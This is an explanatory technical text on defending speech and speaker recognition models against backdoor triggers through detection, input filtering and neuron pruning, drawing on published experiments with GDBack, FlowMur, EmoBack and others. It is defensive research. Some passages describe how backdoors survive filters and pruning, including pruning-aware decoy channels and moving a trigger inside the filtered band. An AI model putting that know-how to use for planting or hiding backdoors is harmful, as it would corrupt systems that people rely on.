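A second check on the flagged recordings can remove most of the false alarms. If it also had 95% detection and a 1% false alarm rate, and its mistakes were independent of the first detector's, about 90 real alarms and 100 false ones would remain. Running the same detector twice would not achieve this, because a clean recording with an unusually stable label will probably look suspicious again. Asking the user to repeat the request, or comparing the answer with a trusted model's, would give more independent evidence.

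Owners can also learn from alarms they do not investigate individually by counting them for each word or speaker. If false alarms are spread evenly over ten command words, each word gets about 1,000 per million recordings, with a standard deviation of about 32. The 95 real alarms all fall on the target word and raise its count by about three standard deviations. With 251 speakers, each would have about 40 false alarms, and the target would have about 135 alarms in total. In practice, some words and voices cause more false alarms than others, so the owner should compare each count with what a trusted model of the same type produces on the same speech. An attacker who uses the trigger only once or twice would not noticeably change these counts.

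## Filtering speech before recognition

Since most alarms from a detector are false, an owner may prefer to treat every recording before the model receives it. Most treatments take little computation and need no access to the model's internals. A treatment helps only if it removes the trigger and leaves enough of the speech for the model to work. Lan and colleagues reason that a small loss of quality should change the model's answer to triggered speech but not its answer to clean speech, though the opposite happened in several of the tests below.

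### Removing frequencies

A low-pass filter keeps the frequencies below a cutoff and weakens those above it. A band-pass filter keeps the range between two cutoffs, and a band-stop filter removes that range. These filters work best when the trigger and the speech occupy different frequencies. Many speech recognisers already use low-pass filters, and Lan and colleagues note that these easily remove an ultrasonic tone. A band-stop filter could remove a whistle, along with any speech in the same band. None of these filters works well against the sound of rain, which covers too many frequencies, or a change of pace or pitch, which affects the whole voice.

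Downsampling also removes high frequencies. Suppose a recording sampled at 44.1 kHz contains a 21 kHz tone, and the model takes audio sampled at 16 kHz, which can only contain frequencies up to 8 kHz. Good resampling software filters out everything above 8 kHz before calculating the new samples, so the tone never reaches the model.

If the software skips the filter when it resamples the audio to 16 kHz, aliasing moves the 21 kHz tone to 5 kHz. The tone completes 21,000/16,000 = 1.3125 cycles between consecutive samples. The samples don't capture the whole cycle, so they are identical to those of a tone that completes 0.3125 cycles, which has a frequency of 0.3125 × 16,000 = 5,000 Hz. An assessor can check for this by sending the tone through the system's own microphone and looking for a 5 kHz peak in the audio that the model receives.

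Frequency filters may also work against two of the phase triggers. In the versions that Xiong and colleagues tested, PhaseBack changes a few narrow bands between about 30 and 160 Hz, and StealthPhase changes the phase of everything above about 3.3 kHz. A band-pass filter from 300 to 3,400 Hz, the range of a traditional telephone line, should remove almost all of both changes. This is only a prediction, because Xiong's team tested filters only on their own attack. An attacker who expected the filter could move the phase change inside the band.

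### Four treatments against GDBack

Xiong and colleagues ran the most detailed test of this kind on GDBack, their all-pass filter trigger. They resampled the speech to 8 kHz, removed frequencies above 3.4 kHz, changed the phase at random (phase jitter), or passed the speech through a random all-pass filter. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by attack success rate.

| Network | No treatment | Resampling to 8 kHz | Low-pass filter at 3.4 kHz | Phase jitter | Random all-pass filter |
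|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECAPA-TDNN | 98.89%, 99.70% | 10.32%, 91.81% | 13.59%, 98.92% | 98.85%, 99.66% | 98.92%, 99.66% |
| x-vector | 99.56%, 98.71% | 9.98%, 78.40% | 13.39%, 96.82% | 99.56%, 98.65% | 99.56%, 98.75% |
| RawNet3 | 99.33%, 94.89% | 55.60%, 96.72% | 94.13%, 98.21% | 99.22%, 94.85% | 98.31%, 93.40% |

The first two treatments damaged some networks so much that the attack success rate is hard to interpret. Xiong's team measured an untriggered target rate only for unfiltered speech. If all 251 speakers have the same number of test recordings, clean accuracy sets an upper limit on the rate for filtered speech, as with the noise and reverberation results.

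| Treatment | Network | Highest possible untriggered target rate | Smallest effect of the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling to 8 kHz | ECAPA-TDNN | 90% | 2 points |
| Resampling to 8 kHz | x-vector | 90% | None |
| Resampling to 8 kHz | RawNet3 | 45% | 52 points |
| Low-pass filter at 3.4 kHz | ECAPA-TDNN | 87% | 12 points |
| Low-pass filter at 3.4 kHz | x-vector | 87% | 10 points |
| Low-pass filter at 3.4 kHz | RawNet3 | 6% | 92 points |

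The low-pass results for ECAPA-TDNN and the x-vector network don't prove that the trigger survived, because even the last 10 or 12 points could be the result of extra distortion. The RawNet3 result is much stronger evidence that it did.

The networks may differ because the trigger delays some frequencies more than others. The filter settings in the paper imply a delay of about 12 milliseconds at 4 kHz, 2 milliseconds at 3.4 kHz and 0.3 milliseconds at 2 kHz. The low-pass filter therefore removes the strongest part of the trigger and leaves a weaker part below the cutoff. RawNet3, which reads the raw waveform, apparently responds to this weaker part. ECAPA-TDNN hardly responded when the team moved the centre of the delay by 500 Hz, so it may depend on the frequencies that the low-pass filter removes.

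RawNet3's clean accuracy fell to 55.60% after resampling to 8 kHz, which is lower than expected. Audio at 8 kHz can hold frequencies up to 4 kHz, so resampling should remove less of the speech than the 3.4 kHz filter does. The software may have passed the 8 kHz samples to a network that expects 16 kHz, which would make the speech seem twice as fast and an octave higher. If so, the drop is weak evidence of how much the missing frequencies matter. An owner who resamples speech as a defence can avoid this mismatch by converting it back to the model's own rate afterwards.

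Phase jitter and random all-pass filtering had little effect on the model's accuracy or the attack's success. Clean accuracy stayed above 98%, so the model misclassified less than 2% of untriggered speech as the target, and the backdoor therefore clearly survived both treatments. Xiong and colleagues don't state how strong either treatment was, and a stronger version might weaken the attack more.

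There is also a mathematical reason to expect little from random all-pass filters. When speech passes through two filters in a row, their delays add up:

$$\tau_{\text{total}}(\omega) = \tau_{\text{trigger}}(\omega) + \tau_{\text{random}}(\omega)$$

A stable all-pass filter that processes sound as it arrives delays every frequency, so it cannot reduce the trigger's delay at 4 kHz. It could only hide that delay by delaying all the other frequencies by a similar amount. Adding more delay at 4 kHz would not help either, because the attack still worked 99.90% of the time with a delay 40% stronger than in training.

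A defender can remove the delay by running the trigger's filter backwards over a finished recording, but only if they know the filter.

### Median filters

Schoof, Koffas and colleagues (2024), in *EmoBack*, tested three simple treatments on speaker identification models that have an emotional tone as their trigger. The first was a median filter, which replaces each sample with the middle value of a small group around it:

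$$\hat{x}[n] = \text{median}(x[n-k], \dots, x[n+k])$$

With $k = 1$, the group has three samples. The invented example below applies this filter to a waveform with an isolated click and to a series of slowly rising pitch readings from a voice. The first and last values stay the same.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform with a click | 2 | 3 | 4 | 90 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
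| After the filter | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Rising pitch (Hz) | 200 | 202 | 204 | 206 | 208 | 210 | 212 |
| After the filter | 200 | 202 | 204 | 206 | 208 | 210 | 212 |

At the fourth position of the waveform, the filter takes the values 4, 90 and 5 and keeps their median, 5, which removes the click. The pitch readings rise steadily, so the median of every group is already in the middle position and the filter leaves the readings unchanged.

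A real median filter works on the waveform, not on pitch readings, but it preserves a slow change of pitch for the same reason. At a 16 kHz sampling rate, one cycle of a 200 Hz tone takes 80 samples. Nearly every group of three samples rises or falls steadily, so the filter leaves the middle one unchanged. Only the samples at the peaks and troughs change, by about 0.3% at most. The filter also preserves the gradual shortening of the cycles as the voice rises in pitch.

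Most of the sounds that people call clicks are far too long for a median filter to remove. To remove a solid burst of $L$ samples, the filter needs a window of at least $2L + 1$ samples. The clicks that Fortier and colleagues used as triggers lasted 220 milliseconds, or 3,520 samples, so the window would have to be 7,041 samples long. That is almost half a second, which would flatten the voice as well. A median filter suits single-sample spikes, which none of the attacks described here use.

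### Quantisation

Quantisation rounds each sample to a coarser scale. A 16-bit recording stores each sample as a whole number from −32,768 to 32,767. With a step size of $q$, the software replaces a stored value $s$ with

$$\hat{s} = q \times \text{round}(s/q)$$

Rounding 16-bit audio samples to the nearest multiple of 256 leaves about 256 possible values. In silence, a trigger with sample values between −100 and 100 rounds to zero and disappears.

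The same trigger may survive when mixed with speech. A speech sample of 4,950 rounds to 4,864, but if the trigger adds 100, the sample becomes 5,050 and rounds to 5,120. Loud speech pushes the quiet trigger across a rounding boundary often enough to leave some of its pattern in the rounded audio. Larger steps remove more of the trigger but also add more noise, with an average power of roughly $q^2/12$.

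### Squeezing

Squeezing lowers the sampling rate and then raises it again. Proper resampling in both directions would remove every frequency above half the lower rate. The version that Schoof and colleagues define is different. It keeps every second sample and puts zeros in the gaps, which is the same as

$$\hat{x}[n] = \frac{1 + (-1)^n}{2}\, x[n]$$

The result is the original sound at half its amplitude, plus a copy with its frequencies in reverse order. At a sampling rate of 16 kHz, a sound at $f$ Hz also appears at $8{,}000 - f$ Hz. A 6 kHz tone would therefore remain, and a new tone would appear at 2 kHz.

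If the team's software follows this formula exactly, squeezing adds false frequencies and doesn't remove the high ones. That would still disturb a trigger, but removing high frequencies requires a low-pass filter. The formula may be a simplification, since Schoof and colleagues also mention interpolation and attribute the loss of accuracy to missing high frequencies.

### Results for emotional tone

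Schoof and colleagues used two collections of emotional speech, one in English and one in Chinese, each with ten speakers. For these tests they chose the models on which the attack had worked best, at a poisoning rate of 10%. The table shows the two cases in which a treatment worked best, both on ECAPA-TDNN. The last column uses the same upper limit as before.

| Treatment | Trigger | Clean accuracy after treatment | Attack success rate, before and after | Highest possible untriggered target rate |
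|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | Neutral tone, English | 85.07% | 94.11%, 11.78% | 17% |
| Squeezing to 8 kHz | Surprised tone, Chinese | 85.28% | 85.92%, 39.08% | 16% |

Quantisation may have disabled the backdoor completely, because ordinary mistakes could account for all of the remaining 11.78%. After squeezing, however, the trigger must still account for at least 23 points.

Both treatments also reduced the model's clean accuracy. Before treatment, clean accuracy was at least 86.4% for every model in the study and 99.9% for the best one, so it fell by between about 1 and 15 percentage points in these two cases.

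Filtering worked less well for other emotions. For sad and surprised speech, larger quantisation steps sharply reduced clean accuracy while the attack success rate stayed high. The median filter had similar but weaker effects. Schoof and colleagues suggest that sadness and surprise have more prominent acoustic features, which survive the loss of detail. *You Are the Trigger*, which presents the speaker-activated backdoor, claims more broadly that triggers based on natural properties of speech are robust to input filters. The results for sad and surprised speech mostly fit this claim, but the neutral tone is an exception.

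Because the good results depended on particular settings, Schoof and colleagues doubt that the treatments are practical unless the defender knows the details of the attack. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the attack success rate to choose a step size, and can only increase the step size until clean accuracy falls to the lowest acceptable level. If the trigger is a sad tone, this could make the model less accurate without removing the backdoor.

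A low attack success rate also doesn't show that the model gives the right answer. Schoof's team relabelled speech in the trigger tone as the target speaker to plant this backdoor. If the trigger was neutral speech, for example, the model had no correctly labelled neutral speech to learn from, so it might name a third person once the backdoor stops working. An assessor should therefore measure how often the model identifies the true speaker in treated speech that contains the trigger, as Xin and Lv did for SpeechGuard, which cleans only the recordings its detector flags.

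### Deleting samples, adding noise and compressing

Lan and colleagues tested what they call a filter on FlowMur, their quiet noise trigger, and on whistles at fixed and varying positions. It deletes a chosen share of the audio samples and does not select frequencies. If it deletes one sample in five at regular intervals and closes the gaps, the recording becomes 20% shorter and every frequency rises by a quarter, or almost four semitones. Deleting samples at random would also add irregular distortion. They write that they chose the samples uniformly, which could mean at regular intervals or at random.

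All three attacks weakened as the team deleted more samples, in both English and Persian, but FlowMur weakened most slowly. Deleting enough samples to stop FlowMur also reduced clean accuracy substantially, so Lan and colleagues conclude that a defender would struggle to balance the two. They show these results only as curves. FlowMur also started with a much higher attack success rate than either whistle attack, which makes the comparison uneven.

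Added noise can cover a quiet trigger. When Lan's team compared the FlowMur trigger with whistles in listening tests, the trigger was 30 decibels quieter than the speech. Noise 20 decibels below the speech would have ten times the trigger's power. Another of the team's experiments suggests that noise can disable a very quiet trigger. When they made the trigger 50 decibels quieter than the speech, the attack success rate dropped suddenly on the Persian recordings, which came from noisy places, but not on the English ones, which came from quiet places.

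An attacker can respond by making the trigger louder, but people may then notice it. Noise may also do little against a trigger that changes the speech itself. In the earlier tests at 20 decibels, noise harmed ordinary recognition far more than it weakened GDBack.

Compression formats such as MP3 save space by discarding sounds that people are unlikely to hear, usually quiet ones close to louder ones in time or frequency. Attackers often hide triggers in the same places. The pitch with masking attack, for example, hides a short tone under the loudest part of the speech. Compression might remove the tone, but the attacker can make it loud enough to survive. Xiong and colleagues list compression among the treatments that can disrupt triggers, but note that these treatments can also harm ordinary recognition.

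Compression could also activate a CBA backdoor, which uses compression as its trigger. The assessor can check for this by measuring the untriggered target rate with compression switched on. A high rate could also mean that compression has damaged the speech and the model tends to output one label when its confidence is low. To distinguish these cases, the assessor can run the same compressed speech through a trusted model of the same type. If only the suspect model keeps outputting one label, compression is probably acting as a trigger.

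### Voice activity detection

A voice activity detector divides a recording into short frames and passes the model only the frames it classifies as speech. The simplest kind keeps any frame that is loud enough, so it would also keep a car horn. Better detectors use a neural network trained to distinguish speech from other sounds.

Suppose the trigger is half a second of a forklift's reversing alarm, followed by a pause of 0.3 seconds and then two seconds of speech. Speech detectors usually keep a short margin around the speech so that they don't cut off quiet consonants. With a margin of 0.2 seconds on each side, the detector removes the whole alarm. If the alarm ends just as the speech begins, its last 0.2 seconds reach the model. That may be enough to activate the backdoor, because everyday sounds lasting a tenth of a second worked as triggers more than 90% of the time in *Natural Backdoor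 Attacks on Speech Recognition Models*. A test should therefore vary the gap between trigger and speech.

Bartolini and colleagues attacked Whisper with environmental sounds placed before or after the speech. According to *You Are the Trigger*, by a team at Imperial College, Bartolini's team showed that voice activity detection can mitigate this attack because the trigger has nothing to do with speech. *You Are the Trigger* gives no figures for this, so an owner should measure the remaining attack success rate and the word error rate on the system's own recordings. The owner should check the number of deleted words in particular, since a detector that is too strict will cut off the beginnings and ends of sentences.

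Most of Bartolini's sounds also made the model output a command when nobody was speaking. A good speech detector would not pass this audio to the model, which would prevent the command.

Voice activity detection cannot remove a trigger that plays during speech, because it keeps the speech frames along with whatever the attacker has added to them. The noise bursts in *GhostWord* cover individual words, and FlowMur's trigger can appear anywhere in the recording. Rain used as a trigger may last the whole recording.

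### Voice anonymisation

Voice anonymisation makes a recording sound like someone else while keeping the words. Typical software separates the words from the characteristics of the voice, replaces the voice and generates new speech. This suits command recognition and transcription, which need only the words. In speaker identification and verification, it would destroy the information the model relies on.

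The Imperial College team tried it against their speaker-activated backdoor. Anonymisation reduced how often the backdoor activated, but an adaptive attacker evaded the defence.

Anonymisation software that always gives the same person the same new voice may simply replace one recognisable voice with another. Choosing a new voice at random for each recording should make it harder for an attacker to prepare. The pace and rhythm of the speech may also remain after anonymisation and help to identify the speaker. An assessor should compare each speaker's word error rate before and after anonymisation, because the software may handle some voices or accents worse than others.

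Anonymisation might also remove a converted-voice trigger in command recognition, unless the new voice resembles the attacker's. It might also work against timbre leakage, which converts only some of the sounds in a recording and has no separate frequency band for a filter to remove. Anonymisation would replace both the original timbre and the leaked one, although traces of the change could remain. Huang and colleagues describe their attack as more robust than earlier ones. They add that an attacker who faces a strong defence can switch to a new timbre, which requires some further training of the model. The owner can prevent this by controlling who can change the model.

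### Filtering the training speech as well

Xiong's, Schoof's and Lan's teams all applied their treatments to models trained on untreated speech. An owner who still has the training data could treat it the same way and train a new model.

This would probably recover much of the lost clean accuracy. RawNet3 recognised 94.13% of speakers from speech without frequencies above 3.4 kHz, even though it had never trained on such speech. The lower frequencies evidently contain enough information to tell most of the 251 speakers apart, and ECAPA-TDNN might learn to use it.

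The effect on the backdoor depends on how much of the trigger the treatment removes. Suppose the attacker in the invented example of the ten-word recogniser had used an ultrasonic tone. If the company properly resamples all 10,000 training recordings to 16 kHz, the 500 poisoned ones lose the tone and become ordinary recordings of other words, mislabelled "open". The other nine words have 9,000 recordings in total, so there are 17 correct labels for each wrong one. The model would have no trigger to learn and would probably lose little accuracy.

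Filtering the training data as well could weaken the defence if the filter removes only part of the trigger. A model trained on untreated speech learns the full trigger, so the backdoor may fail when a filter weakens that trigger during use. A model trained on treated speech can learn the weakened trigger instead. After a 3.4 kHz filter, GDBack still delays some frequencies by up to 2 milliseconds more than others, and a network could learn that pattern. Quantised neutral speech still sounds neutral, so in a model trained on it, the neutral tone might activate the backdoor again.

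Xiong's, Schoof's and Lan's teams did not test this, and the nearest evidence is mixed. In *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models*, an ultrasonic tone hardly worked on spoken commands, probably because it was missing from both the training and the test data. However, Cai and colleagues report high success rates for such a tone on the same collection of commands.

An owner can test this directly with practice models. The assessor poisons a dataset with a known trigger, trains one model on the untreated recordings and another on the treated ones, and gives both models treated test speech with and without the trigger. Comparing their attack success rates, untriggered target rates and clean accuracy would show whether the second model has relearned what is left of the trigger. Each kind of model needs several training runs.

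The practice triggers should include some designed to survive the filtering. GDBack also works with other centre frequencies, so an attacker who knew that the owner would remove everything above 3.4 kHz could choose a lower one, and most of the trigger would pass through the filter.

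## Pruning neurons from a backdoored model

Pruning is meant to remove a backdoor from the model by switching off the neurons that ordinary speech barely activates. A filter leaves the backdoor in place, so it has to process every recording for as long as the system is in use. To prune the model, the owner needs the model file and some clean recordings, but doesn't need to know the trigger.

Pruning relies on the fact that a network usually has more neurons than its task requires. In their street sign tests, Gu and colleagues found that triggered images activated neurons that stayed idle on clean ones. If a speech backdoor also depends on neurons that are idle on clean audio, removing them should disable it with little effect on ordinary recognition.

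### The procedure

In a convolutional network, each neuron slides one small filter across the whole recording and produces a value at every position. These values form a channel, and pruning the neuron means setting its whole channel to zero. With $N$ clean recordings $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and $M$ positions in each, the average activation of channel $c$ is

$$A_c = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{m=1}^{M} a_{c,m}(x_i)$$

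where $a_{c,m}(x_i)$ is the channel's value at position $m$ of recording $x_i$. The owner then works through these steps:

1. Decide how much clean accuracy the system can afford to lose.
2. Run clean recordings through the model and calculate $A_c$ for every channel in the chosen layer.
3. Switch off the channel with the lowest average.
4. Measure clean accuracy again, on different clean recordings.
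5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until accuracy falls below the limit, then restore the last channel removed.

Liu and colleagues proposed this defence in *Fine-Pruning* and found that pruning goes through roughly three phases. At first it removes channels that neither clean nor triggered inputs use, so clean accuracy and the attack success rate stay the same. It then removes channels that only the trigger uses, and the attack success rate falls. After that it removes channels that clean inputs need, and clean accuracy falls too. The owner doesn't know the trigger, so they see only the fall in clean accuracy.

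### An example with eight channels

Suppose the invented company's ten-word recogniser has a layer with eight channels, and the trigger makes the model output "open". The table gives average activations for two versions of the model that behave identically on clean speech but have backdoors in different places.

| Channel | Clean speech, both versions | Triggered speech, separate backdoor | Triggered speech, shared backdoor |
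|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 3.10 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 2.80 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 7 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 3.40 |
| 8 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 4.10 |

The separate backdoor uses channels 3 and 4, which are otherwise almost idle. The shared backdoor makes channels 7 and 8, the busiest on normal speech, respond more strongly than usual. In both versions, the company removes channels 1 through 7 in order.

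| Channels removed | Clean accuracy, both versions | Attack success rate, separate backdoor | Attack success rate, shared backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 97% | 97% |
| 1 | 95% | 97% | 97% |
| 2 | 95% | 97% | 97% |
| 3 | 95% | 58% | 97% |
| 4 | 95% | 1% | 97% |
| 5 | 86% | 2% | 96% |
| 6 | 64% | 4% | 91% |
| 7 | 35% | 7% | 62% |

The company will accept a loss of up to 4 percentage points in accuracy. Removing the fifth channel lowers accuracy by 9 points, so the company restores that channel and leaves the other four out. This removes the separate backdoor, whose remaining 1% success rate is about what ordinary mistakes would produce if spread evenly over the wrong words. The shared backdoor still works as well as before.

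The company can't tell which of these results it has, because clean accuracy is the same for both. More pruning wouldn't help, because with seven channels removed, the model gets only about a third of the words right and the shared backdoor still works most of the time.

### Fine-pruning

Fine-pruning adds a short round of training on clean recordings after pruning. This restores some of the lost accuracy and can also weaken a backdoor in channels that clean speech activates.

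The two steps reach different channels because of the way networks learn. In many networks, the value of a channel at one position is

$$a = \max(0,\; w \cdot z + b)$$

where $z$ is the input from the previous layer and $w$ and $b$ are numbers learned in training. If $w \cdot z + b$ is well below zero for every clean recording, the output is always zero, and a small change to $w$ makes no difference to it. Training on clean speech therefore leaves $w$ alone, and a backdoor in such a channel survives. Pruning removes exactly these idle channels. Channels 7 and 8 in the example would survive pruning, but training would adjust them, although nothing guarantees that the adjustment would remove their response to the trigger.

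In 2018, Liu's team tested both methods on the spoken-digit recogniser described at the start, whose trigger was a fixed noise pattern. They pruned only the last of its five convolutional layers, which had 256 channels, and stopped when clean accuracy dropped by more than 4%. They also built a pruning-aware attack, in which an attacker who controls training makes clean speech and the backdoor depend on the same small group of channels. In the speech model, this group was about 15% of the layer's channels. The others are decoys that a defender will remove first.

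| Attack | Treatment | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 99.0% | 77.0% |
| Ordinary | Pruning | About 95% | 13% |
| Ordinary | Fine-pruning | 98.8% | 2.0% |
| Pruning-aware | None | 98.8% | 78.0% |
| Pruning-aware | Pruning | About 44% | 13% |
| Pruning-aware | Fine-pruning | 98.6% | 0% |

Pruning alone left some of the ordinary backdoor in place. The attack still succeeded 13% of the time, and with clean accuracy at about 95%, errors unrelated to the backdoor could account for at most 5 of those percentage points. After fine-pruning, the attack success rate was 2.0%, and such errors could account for more than half of it.

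Against the pruning-aware attack, the defender had to lose more than half of the model's accuracy to reach the same 13% attack success rate. Fine-pruning removed that backdoor completely. Liu and colleagues write that fine-tuning alone works equally well against this attack, but in their speech experiment it left an attack success rate of 52.0%. Removing the decoys evidently helped, though the paper doesn't explain why.

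These are good results for the defender, but they come from one small recogniser and one added sound. Liu and colleagues also caution that all their networks were of the same general type, so the defence may not work on other types.

### Results on later attacks

In later tests on speech, pruning has mostly been less effective as a defense. None of the four teams below retrained a model after pruning it. Lan's team say they tested FlowMur against fine-pruning, but they describe only ranking and removing neurons.

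| Trigger | Effect of increasing the pruning |
|---|---|
| Whistle | Attack success falls first, then clean accuracy |
| Emotional tone (EmoBack) | Attack success falls partway with little loss of accuracy, at the best settings |
| Timbre leakage (Pmeta-TLA) | Both fall roughly together |
| All-pass filter (GDBack) | Attack success falls substantially only when clean accuracy does |
| Optimised noise (FlowMur) | Clean accuracy falls first, then attack success |

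Schoof and colleagues had the most success against a trigger that changes the speech itself. They pruned speaker identification models whose backdoors were triggered by an emotional tone, and varied both the share of neurons removed from each layer and the share of convolutional layers pruned, counting back from the last. In early trials, pruning only the last layer hardly affected some of the backdoors. Removing a small share of neurons from many layers worked best. They report that pruning several layers reduced the attack success rate by up to 41.4%, with what they call a negligible loss of clean accuracy.

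The 41.4% fall could be in percentage points or relative to the original rate. In an earlier preprint, Schoof and colleagues put the fall at around 40% and gave the example of a surprised tone in English speech. They pruned only models with a male target speaker. Before pruning, attacks on the two most vulnerable networks with such a target succeeded between 77.6% and 94.0% of the time on the English recordings, depending on the emotion. If the 41.4% figure also comes from that example, pruning would leave a success rate between 36% and 53% if the fall is in percentage points, or between 45% and 55% if it is relative.

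Backdoors triggered by a surprised tone weakened faster than those triggered by a neutral tone, which often kept working while clean accuracy fell. The preprint suggests that neutral speech may activate the network's neurons strongly, so pruning doesn't remove them.

Lan and colleagues again compared FlowMur with whistles. When they pruned the models with whistle backdoors, attack success fell before clean accuracy, as Liu's team had described, for both English commands and Persian football terms. With FlowMur, little changed until they had removed more than half of the neurons, and then clean accuracy fell first. The whistle backdoors were weaker to begin with, but that doesn't explain the difference in order.

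When Huang and colleagues pruned two command recognition models that contained timbre leakage backdoors, attack success and clean accuracy fell together. They had trained these models with their own method, which plants several backdoors at once and reduces conflicts between learning the backdoors and learning normal speech. This training could itself cause the backdoors and normal speech recognition to rely on the same neurons, so the result is weak evidence of how well pruning would work if an attacker planted the same trigger only by poisoning data.

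Xiong and colleagues tested pruning against GDBack on ECAPA-TDNN models trained on LibriSpeech and VoxCeleb1. Attack success fell only a little until they pruned enough to noticeably reduce clean accuracy. The attacker had only altered the training data, so a backdoor can resist pruning even when nobody designed the training procedure to protect it.

### Do newer backdoors use the same neurons as normal speech?

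Lan and colleagues conclude that pruning can't distinguish FlowMur's backdoor neurons from normal ones. Huang and colleagues argue that pruning relies on the backdoor and clean speech using mostly separate neurons, and that this isn't true of their trigger because it is complex and affects the whole recording. Both explanations may be right, but the teams infer the overlap from the curves and don't report the neuron activations that would confirm it.

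Liu's team directly measured the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer for clean and triggered inputs. In a face recognition model with an ordinary backdoor, the trigger activated neurons that were inactive for clean faces. In the pruning-aware version, clean and triggered faces activated the same neurons. The team reports similar patterns for speech.

FlowMur gives some independent reason to expect the backdoor to share neurons with normal recognition of the target word. Its noise can push even a normally trained model towards that word, so it probably activates neurons that a clean network already uses for it.

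A pruning curve can't settle whether a backdoor has its own channels, because it shows the effect of removing neurons in only one order. Suppose channels 3 and 4 in the example also averaged 1.7 on clean speech, but later layers didn't use that activity. Pruning would then remove channels 5, 6 and 7 before channels 3 and 4. Clean accuracy would collapse before the backdoor was removed, so the curve would look like that of a shared backdoor even though this one had two channels of its own.

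Averaging can also make a useful channel look idle. In a model with 251 speakers, a channel with an activation of 5 for one speaker and zero for everyone else averages only 0.02, if all the speakers have the same number of recordings. Pruning would remove it early, and the model might stop recognising that speaker. The GDBack models had 251 speakers, so this could explain some of their early loss of accuracy. Pruning can also miss a backdoor that is in an unpruned layer or that works by suppressing normally active neurons, as Liu and colleagues point out.

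A researcher who knows the trigger can test the explanation directly by measuring how much each channel responds to it:

$$d_c = \left|A_c^{\text{triggered}} - A_c^{\text{clean}}\right|$$

The researcher then removes channels in descending order of $d_c$. If attack success drops sharply while clean accuracy holds, the backdoor had its own channels and the usual ranking missed them. If both fall together, the backdoor probably shares channels with normal speech. In one version of the eight-channel example, channels 3 and 4 would rank highest. In the other, the highest would be channels 7 and 8, which the model can't do without.

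The curves for FlowMur, Pmeta-TLA and GDBack also lack an untriggered target rate. They are good evidence that these backdoors survive light pruning, which leaves clean accuracy high, but weaker evidence about heavy pruning.

These tests left out the retraining step, so they don't show whether full fine-pruning would work on these attacks. Liu's pruning-aware speech backdoor resisted pruning and mostly resisted fine-tuning, but combining the two removed it. The same might happen with a newer trigger, but an owner can't count on that for GDBack, because fine-tuning alone had little effect on it.

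### Cleaning the audio before pruning

Pruning requires clean recordings, and a defender who distrusts the training data may have none that are certainly clean. *Towards Robust Speech Models* (2025) proposes making some with an enhancement network, which splits each available recording into a speech track and a noise track and keeps the speech. The defender uses the cleaned recordings to rank and prune the neurons, then fine-tunes the model.

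The ten labels in the study's test stood for different speakers from a Mandarin collection, so the task was speaker identification, although the study calls it speech recognition. The model was a small convolutional network. The next table gives the attack success rates after the whole treatment.

| Trigger | Attack success rate after treatment |
|---|---|
| Aircraft noise | 1.43% |
| Birdsong | Below 3% |
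| Train | Below 3% |
| Buzzer | 0% |
| Pitch with masking | 22.57% |
| Converted voice | 26.86% |

The abstract gives pitch with masking and converted voice as example triggers and reports that attack success fell below 1.5%. In the detailed results, attack success did not fall below that level for either trigger. The 1.43% in the table is for aircraft noise.

The good results are all for triggers that add everyday sounds. The enhancement network was trained to separate speech from recordings of everyday noise, so it should handle these triggers best. The defence depends mostly on pruning and fine-tuning when the trigger is a change of pitch or voice. The study did not test phase triggers, emotional tone or optimised noise, the triggers against which an owner most needs a better defence.

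The two high figures may overstate how much of the backdoors remains, because with only ten speakers a clean model would also sometimes mistake an altered voice for the target's.

The rule for when to stop pruning is a more serious problem. In *Towards Robust Speech Models*, the defender prunes until the attack success rate falls below a chosen value, but the paper also assumes that the defender doesn't know the trigger and so couldn't measure that rate. Pruning about half of the neurons gave the best overall results, which were also judged partly by attack success rate. A defender who has to rely on accuracy on clean audio might stop at a different point and get a worse result.

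### Choosing the layer, the clean data and the stopping point

The last convolutional layer is a reasonable place to start. Liu and colleagues chose it because later layers combine what earlier ones have learned, so pruning there has a larger effect on the model's behaviour. If this doesn't work on practice models with known triggers, Schoof and colleagues' results suggest removing a small share of channels from many layers instead. It is better to choose an exact number of layers than a percentage because, as they suggest in the preprint, 20% and 30% of the convolutional layers can be the same number in a small network such as x-vector.

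All the pruning results above come from models that choose from a fixed list of words or speakers, so there is less evidence to guide the owner of any other kind of speech model. When pruning a transcription model, the owner would track word error rate instead of clean accuracy. For speaker verification, the owner would track the equal error rate for people who were not in the training data. In an audio language model, the encoder is probably the best place to start pruning, because it carried most of the transcription backdoor in tests by Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues.

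The clean recordings should cover every word or speaker and the conditions in which the system is used. If they all come from a quiet studio, channels that help with noisy speech will look idle and pruning will remove them. The owner needs one set of recordings to rank the channels, another to decide when to stop pruning and a third to measure the final accuracy.

A few poisoned recordings in the ranking set may do no harm, but many can keep pruning from removing the backdoor. In the eight-channel example, if 5% of the recordings contained the trigger, the average for channel 3 would rise from 0.04 to 0.19, and pruning would still remove it before channel 5. If 25% contained the trigger, the averages for channels 3 and 4 would be 0.81 and 0.75, both above channel 5's 0.70. Pruning would then reach channel 5 first, break the accuracy limit and stop with the backdoor intact.

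Ordinary speech can also contain a trigger. If the owner suspects that the trigger is an emotional tone or an everyday sound such as rain, they should leave recordings that contain it out of the ranking set, because these will activate the backdoor's channels and make those channels look useful. The set for checking accuracy should still include these recordings, correctly labelled, since the system has to recognise such speech.

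The owner should set the stopping limit before looking at any results, based on how much accuracy loss the system can tolerate. Liu's 4% is only a starting point. The test has to be large enough to detect the loss. At an accuracy of 95%, the margin of error is about 1 percentage point with 2,000 recordings but about 3 points with 200, so an owner using the smaller test could easily stop pruning too early or too late. The limit can be looser if the owner plans to fine-tune afterwards, because training may recover some of the lost accuracy.

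Limiting the loss of average accuracy isn't enough by itself. In a system with 251 speakers, pruning could leave the system unable to recognise one person and lower the average by only 0.4 points. The owner should therefore also limit the loss for any single word or speaker.

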